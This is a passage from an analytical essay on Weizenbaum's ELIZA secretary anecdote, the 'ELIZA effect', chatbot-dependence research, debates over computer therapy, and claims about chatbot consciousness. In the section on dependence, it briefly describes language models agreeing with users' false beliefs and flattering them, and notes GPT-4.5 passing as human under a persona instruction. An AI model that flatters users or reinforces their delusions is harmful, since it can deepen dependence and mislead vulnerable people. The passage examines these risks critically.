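In both studies, knowing that the partner is a machine weakens the emotional effect, even when the machine writes far better than DOCTOR did. This makes it less likely that the secretary, who had watched Weizenbaum build the program, formed a strong attachment in two or three exchanges. It doesn't make the explanations based on privacy any less likely.

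### Being fooled and becoming dependent

ELIZA has also taken part in modern versions of Turing's test, which measure something different. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decide which was the person. Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, they picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person.

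ELIZA's score of 23% doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of the judges felt understood, though it sounds high for a program from the 1960s. In an earlier test by the same researchers, ELIZA did better than the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, as Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) notes. Some judges in that test took ELIZA for an uncooperative human because they thought it was too bad to be a modern AI. Such judgments are also noisy, since judges in the same test correctly identified real humans only 63% of the time.

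Attachment takes longer to measure. The closest thing to a direct test is a randomized trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

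People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this could mean that heavy use makes people dependent, or that people who are already lonely or inclined to depend on it use it more. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show how the same people would have fared without one.

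People whom the researchers asked to discuss personal matters tended to become slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything, though they also ended up slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. So even if DOCTOR's users did confide in it, that would be poor evidence that they were becoming attached to it.

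## How the passage has been used in debates about chatbots

The earliest dispute over DOCTOR was about medicine. A month after Weizenbaum's first ELIZA paper came out, Colby, Watt and Gilbert published *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966) in a medical journal. They thought a time-shared computer could treat several hundred patients an hour, with human therapists designing and running it. Kenneth Colby had a practical reason for wanting this. According to 99% Invisible, he had worked at an underfunded state mental hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month.

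Weizenbaum's first published response, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, was mild. He anticipated two questions from readers and called the one about psychotherapy the less important. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, though the work "may conceivably lead to some therapeutic developments." He mentioned that Colby planned to use conversational programs with real patients. His only doubt was technical, since so many programming problems remained that it would take a very long time.

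By 1976 Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy no longer depended on whether it would work. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his view that there are tasks computers "ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes the passage on psychiatry, where Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may even get some right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He later called computerized psychiatry "an obscene idea". McCorduck recalls on 99% Invisible that he attacked Colby at professional meetings, called Colby's work wicked and said that Colby should be punished for it.

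Colby gave his best-known reply in a news interview years later. He said many therapists claim that a patient can't change without a live, warm human body in the room, but "that's an opinion, that's not a fact." This is a good answer to those therapists, since researchers can test whether patients improve, but it doesn't answer the moral objection Weizenbaum made in 1976, because he had already granted that a computer might get things right. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered that objection more directly, writing that computer therapy "would be moral if it would cure people."

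Weizenbaum took the secretary's request as a sign of how easily people treat a program as a confidant. Colby, who needed patients to talk to a program, could have seen it as a sign that they would. Both men believed that people would confide in a computer, but they disagreed about whether anyone should build a medical service that relied on this.

### The name "ELIZA effect"

Weizenbaum described people's reactions to DOCTOR but did not name the phenomenon. *Inventing ELIZA* reports that the term "ELIZA effect" was appearing in online forums by 1991 and that people had already used it for decades, but gives no earlier date.

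Berry and Ciston give the two definitions of the ELIZA effect that writers quote most often. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, described it in *Life on the Screen* (1997) as a tendency to treat responsive programs "as more intelligent than they really are." She added that very little interactivity is enough to make people project their own complexity onto the program.

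Hofstadter's definition of the ELIZA effect concerns how people interpret a program's output, so it covers someone who overestimates a program after reading a printout, even without ever typing to it. Turkle's applies only to programs that respond, and it concerns how people treat a program, which may differ from what they believe about it. The secretary fits Turkle's definition a little better, because she could have treated DOCTOR as a listener while knowing it was a program. But neither definition mentions emotional involvement, which was the subject of Weizenbaum's sentence about her.

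Later writers have stretched the term "ELIZA effect" beyond Hofstadter's definition. Smithsonian magazine applies it to projecting human qualities onto machines in general. In an article for History.com, Korducki quotes Weizenbaum's sentence about "delusional thinking" and says this phenomenon became known as the ELIZA effect. Gleick calls the effect a "delusion." Hofstadter's definition also covers people who slightly overestimate how well a program understands a sentence, and few people would call that a delusion.

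In a series on the history of language processing, IEEE Spectrum states that Weizenbaum himself "called this the Eliza effect". This is probably wrong, since he doesn't use the name in the 1967 paper or the 1976 passage, and Berry and Ciston treat it as a later coinage. IEEE Spectrum also says he believed that humanity would collectively suffer from the effect in the digital age, but the sentence it draws on is only about how brief use of one program affected some people he had observed.

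### The passage after ChatGPT

In September 2023, shortly after ChatGPT gained a voice mode, OpenAI's head of safety posted that she had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it about stress and work-life balance. She wrote that she had felt "heard & warm", and added, "Never tried therapy before but this is probably it?" Some observers cited ELIZA in response. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* opens with the post, then presents the secretary story as a warning that people would form harmful attachments to machines and trust machines' decisions over human judgment.

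The comparison between the OpenAI employee and Weizenbaum's secretary is better than many, because both women knew they were using a program and neither claimed it was a person. The employee also described what she felt, which the secretary does not do in any surviving source. But feeling heard during one conversation is very different from a harmful attachment. The more questionable part of the post was the guess that this was probably therapy, and Weizenbaum's dispute with Colby is more relevant to that guess than the secretary's story is.

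By 2026 the sentence about "delusional thinking" was also circulating without the story. The programmer Simon Willison posted it on his blog on March 8 with only Weizenbaum's name and the year, and added no comment (Willison 2026). It probably appealed to people because it matched the news at the time. Smithsonian magazine, which also quotes the sentence, reports that headlines about chatbots setting off paranoid or delusional thinking had become increasingly common, and that some of the people affected had no history of mental illness. Weizenbaum seems to have anticipated this last group with his phrase "quite normal people."

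Weizenbaum was not describing psychiatric symptoms, even though the sentence reads well that way today. He reported nobody who became paranoid or lost touch with reality after using DOCTOR.

An excerpt from *Inventing ELIZA*, published in July 2026, argues that products like ChatGPT use a chat window much like Weizenbaum's, and that this "facade" hides statistical prediction, hand-written rules and human labor, leaving users little chance to see why a system produces what it does. This comparison with ELIZA doesn't require the programs to work alike internally. The same month, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted both the 1967 story and the 1976 sentence. He concluded that "Human nature has not changed at all," although chatbots had changed tremendously since the 1960s.

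Some writers use the passage to argue that even a simple program can make people dependent on it. Others cite it as proof that users' impressions are poor evidence of what a machine understands or feels. A third group uses the story to introduce Weizenbaum's view that some roles should stay with humans.

### Can a simple program create dependence?

The argument about dependence is that if people could become emotionally involved within minutes with a program that relied on a short list of keywords, they should become far more involved with a fluent system that is available all day. Gleick has in mind companion apps, which charge monthly fees and advertise characters that "feel alive". Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist quoted in Smithsonian magazine, worries that people can form powerful attachments to bots with no ethical training or oversight.

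Herbert Lin, a technology policy researcher at Stanford who counts Weizenbaum as a key influence, told the magazine that comparing modern chatbots to ELIZA was like saying "a 747 is similar to the Wright brothers' plane." DOCTOR looked for a keyword and rearranged a sentence, while a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text and composes each reply based on the conversation so far.

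Gruber's remark about human nature is the obvious reply, and it is partly right, since whatever made people in 1966 respond to a machine that seemed to listen is presumably still there. But DOCTOR mostly turned users' own words into questions. It couldn't agree with a false belief, add details to support it, or tell the user how perceptive they were. A language model can do all of this for hours. Those abilities may well make dependence and delusion more likely. If they do, the danger comes from things ELIZA lacked, and we can't judge how large it is from the way people responded to ELIZA.

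Dependence also develops over weeks, so the four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues is much better evidence about it than Weizenbaum's passage, despite the trial's limits. The passage is still a good reason to have run such a trial.

### Are users' impressions evidence of a mind?

The passage is most useful against people who infer a mind from how a conversation feels. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins did this in two essays in May 2026 about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, it alluded to a paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel and said it didn't know whether it had an inner life. Later he gave it the text of a novel he was writing. He found its response so subtle and sensitive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

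Gleick responds to Dawkins in a review of *Inventing ELIZA* and a new book by Turkle, published in the November 5, 2026 issue of *The New York Review of Books*. After discussing Dawkins, he cites Weizenbaum's secretary and the sentence about delusion. He also points out that Nagel's paper was no doubt in Claude's training text. Dawkins writes that he would feel almost as embarrassed confessing something shameful to the program as to a human friend, and that he totally forgets it is a machine while talking to it. Gleick considers this the ELIZA effect in a man better equipped than most to resist it.

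The secretary is an odd example here, because she never said that DOCTOR understood her or was conscious. A better comparison would be the people Weizenbaum found hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human.

A defender of Dawkins has a more serious objection. People know that DOCTOR's users were wrong to see understanding in it because anyone can read the script and find nothing that represents unhappiness. Nobody can settle the question for Claude by reading its parts in the same way. The ELIZA case therefore shows that an impression of understanding can be false, but leaves open whether the impression that Claude understands is false.

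Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thinks the old diagnosis still applies. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026), she argues that people make themselves intelligible to each other by working it out together in an open world, and that this capacity can't be reduced to the digital input a computer needs. She thinks this difference has survived every change of technique since ELIZA. If she is right, Claude's fluency is irrelevant, but her argument depends on a view of understanding that the history of ELIZA can't establish.

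Weizenbaum himself held a different view in 1967. He wrote that even humans could not have "total understanding" of each other, so a machine's understanding had to mean understanding well enough for some purpose. He added that people feel understood when a partner asks relevant questions and finally solves their problem. He was willing to assert that, by such criteria, his programs "understood what they were being told." He had in mind dialogues like the one the new ELIZA held about the area of a ball.

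This suggests a distinction between understanding and consciousness that Dawkins and Gleick both blur. A language model that can discuss a novel in detail has passed a test of understanding in Weizenbaum's 1967 sense, one that DOCTOR would fail at once. But we would expect a program that has learned from millions of human descriptions of feeling to talk well about feelings whether or not it had any, so Dawkins's sense of a friend on the other side is very little evidence of consciousness. Gleick is right on that narrower point, and the comparison with ELIZA supports him.

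### Should some roles stay with humans?

Weizenbaum's moral argument is still current. MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* summarizes a Los Angeles Times article from November 19, 2026, on his warning against handing important decisions to machines. He gave two versions of the argument, and one has held up better than the other.

In the version that journalists like to quote, Weizenbaum wrote that since "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise," we should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Because of the word "now", anyone who believes that computers have since become wise, or soon will, can accept the principle and reject the conclusion. The stricter version rules out giving computers certain tasks, however well they do them.

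The need for care is the strongest reason to reject the stricter version. In a memoir excerpt published by the Computer History Museum, McCorduck asks whether a machine should act as a therapist "even if the alternative was no help at all". Alison Darcy, founder of the company behind the mental health chatbot Woebot, told 99% Invisible that a third of Americans live in areas with effectively no mental health professional nearby. It is hard to tell someone in such a place that she must go without help because it would come from a machine. A critic of the 1976 book, whose review the blogger akito-fujita (2023) reproduces, writes that competent physicians will learn the limits of their tools before using them.

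Weizenbaum had an answer to the point about competent physicians. Berry quotes him warning in 1972 that once a machine gives the verdict, "no human is any longer responsible", and nobody has a basis for challenging it. This is a serious problem if a program decides who goes to a hospital, but less obviously so if it helps somebody get through a bad evening.

Weizenbaum's better objection to the second kind of program is about pretense. Berry reads him as worrying that simulated sympathy turns an encounter that might change both people into an alienating one. Woebot's makers addressed part of this objection by presenting it openly as a robot. They did not address the rest, because Weizenbaum, according to the critic's review, also opposed any substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and Woebot is still a substitute even when users know it is a robot.

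This dispute hardly depends on whether ELIZA resembles a language model or on how Weizenbaum's secretary reacted to DOCTOR. His case against computer psychiatry would be just as strong if she had found the program boring.

### Errors in retellings

Writers often embellish the story, commonly by saying that DOCTOR fooled the secretary. BioniChaos' *ELIZA Simulator & Evolutionary AI Lab* (2026), a teaching website, lists her among the users who attributed "deep empathy, comprehension, and psychological insight" to the program. The summary accompanying the July 2026 excerpt from *Inventing ELIZA* also says the program is known for "fooling" her, but it puts the word in quotation marks and calls this the way the story goes. Gleick slightly overstates her understanding when he writes that she "knew perfectly well how ELIZA worked". Weizenbaum claimed only that she knew it was a program.

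The belief that the secretary typed "Men are all alike" is harder to trace to one writer, because it usually comes from reading the story about her alongside the dialogue. Berry and Ciston warn that later writers have confused the secretary with the "young lady", yet their own post could cause the same confusion. They quote the secretary passage from page 6 of the 1976 book, write "As Weizenbaum goes on to explain", and then quote his introduction to the dialogue from page 3. A reader would naturally conclude that he was still talking about the same woman. Tom Holloway's play *Eliza*, which premiered in Melbourne in 2026, names the secretary Becky and makes her the program's test subject. She confides in the machine, according to Tom O'Dea's description of the plot for IBM Alumni Australia (2026). These choices are fair in a thriller, but the play is not a reliable source for the secretary's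 name.

Weizenbaum wrote that people in general objected when he suggested examining recorded conversations, and he didn't mention the secretary among them. The usual mistake in print is to omit these protests but keep the conclusion he drew from them. Berry's quotation in *The Limits of Computation* goes from Weizenbaum's surprise at users' emotional involvement directly to "clear evidence" that they were treating the computer as a person. The excerpt from *Inventing ELIZA* makes the same connection. In Weizenbaum's book, the evidence was the protests, which are much weaker support than a reader of the shortened version would assume. Berry also dates the sentence about delusion to 1967, which would place Weizenbaum's alarm nine years too early.

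Writers most often add a motive for her request. The host of 99% Invisible explains that she was "so entranced by this chatbot that she didn't want to stop exchanging messages." The New Republic and IEEE Spectrum say more cautiously that she wanted privacy, which is close to what her request implies. The New Republic also dates the scene to 1966, though Weizenbaum wrote only "one day".
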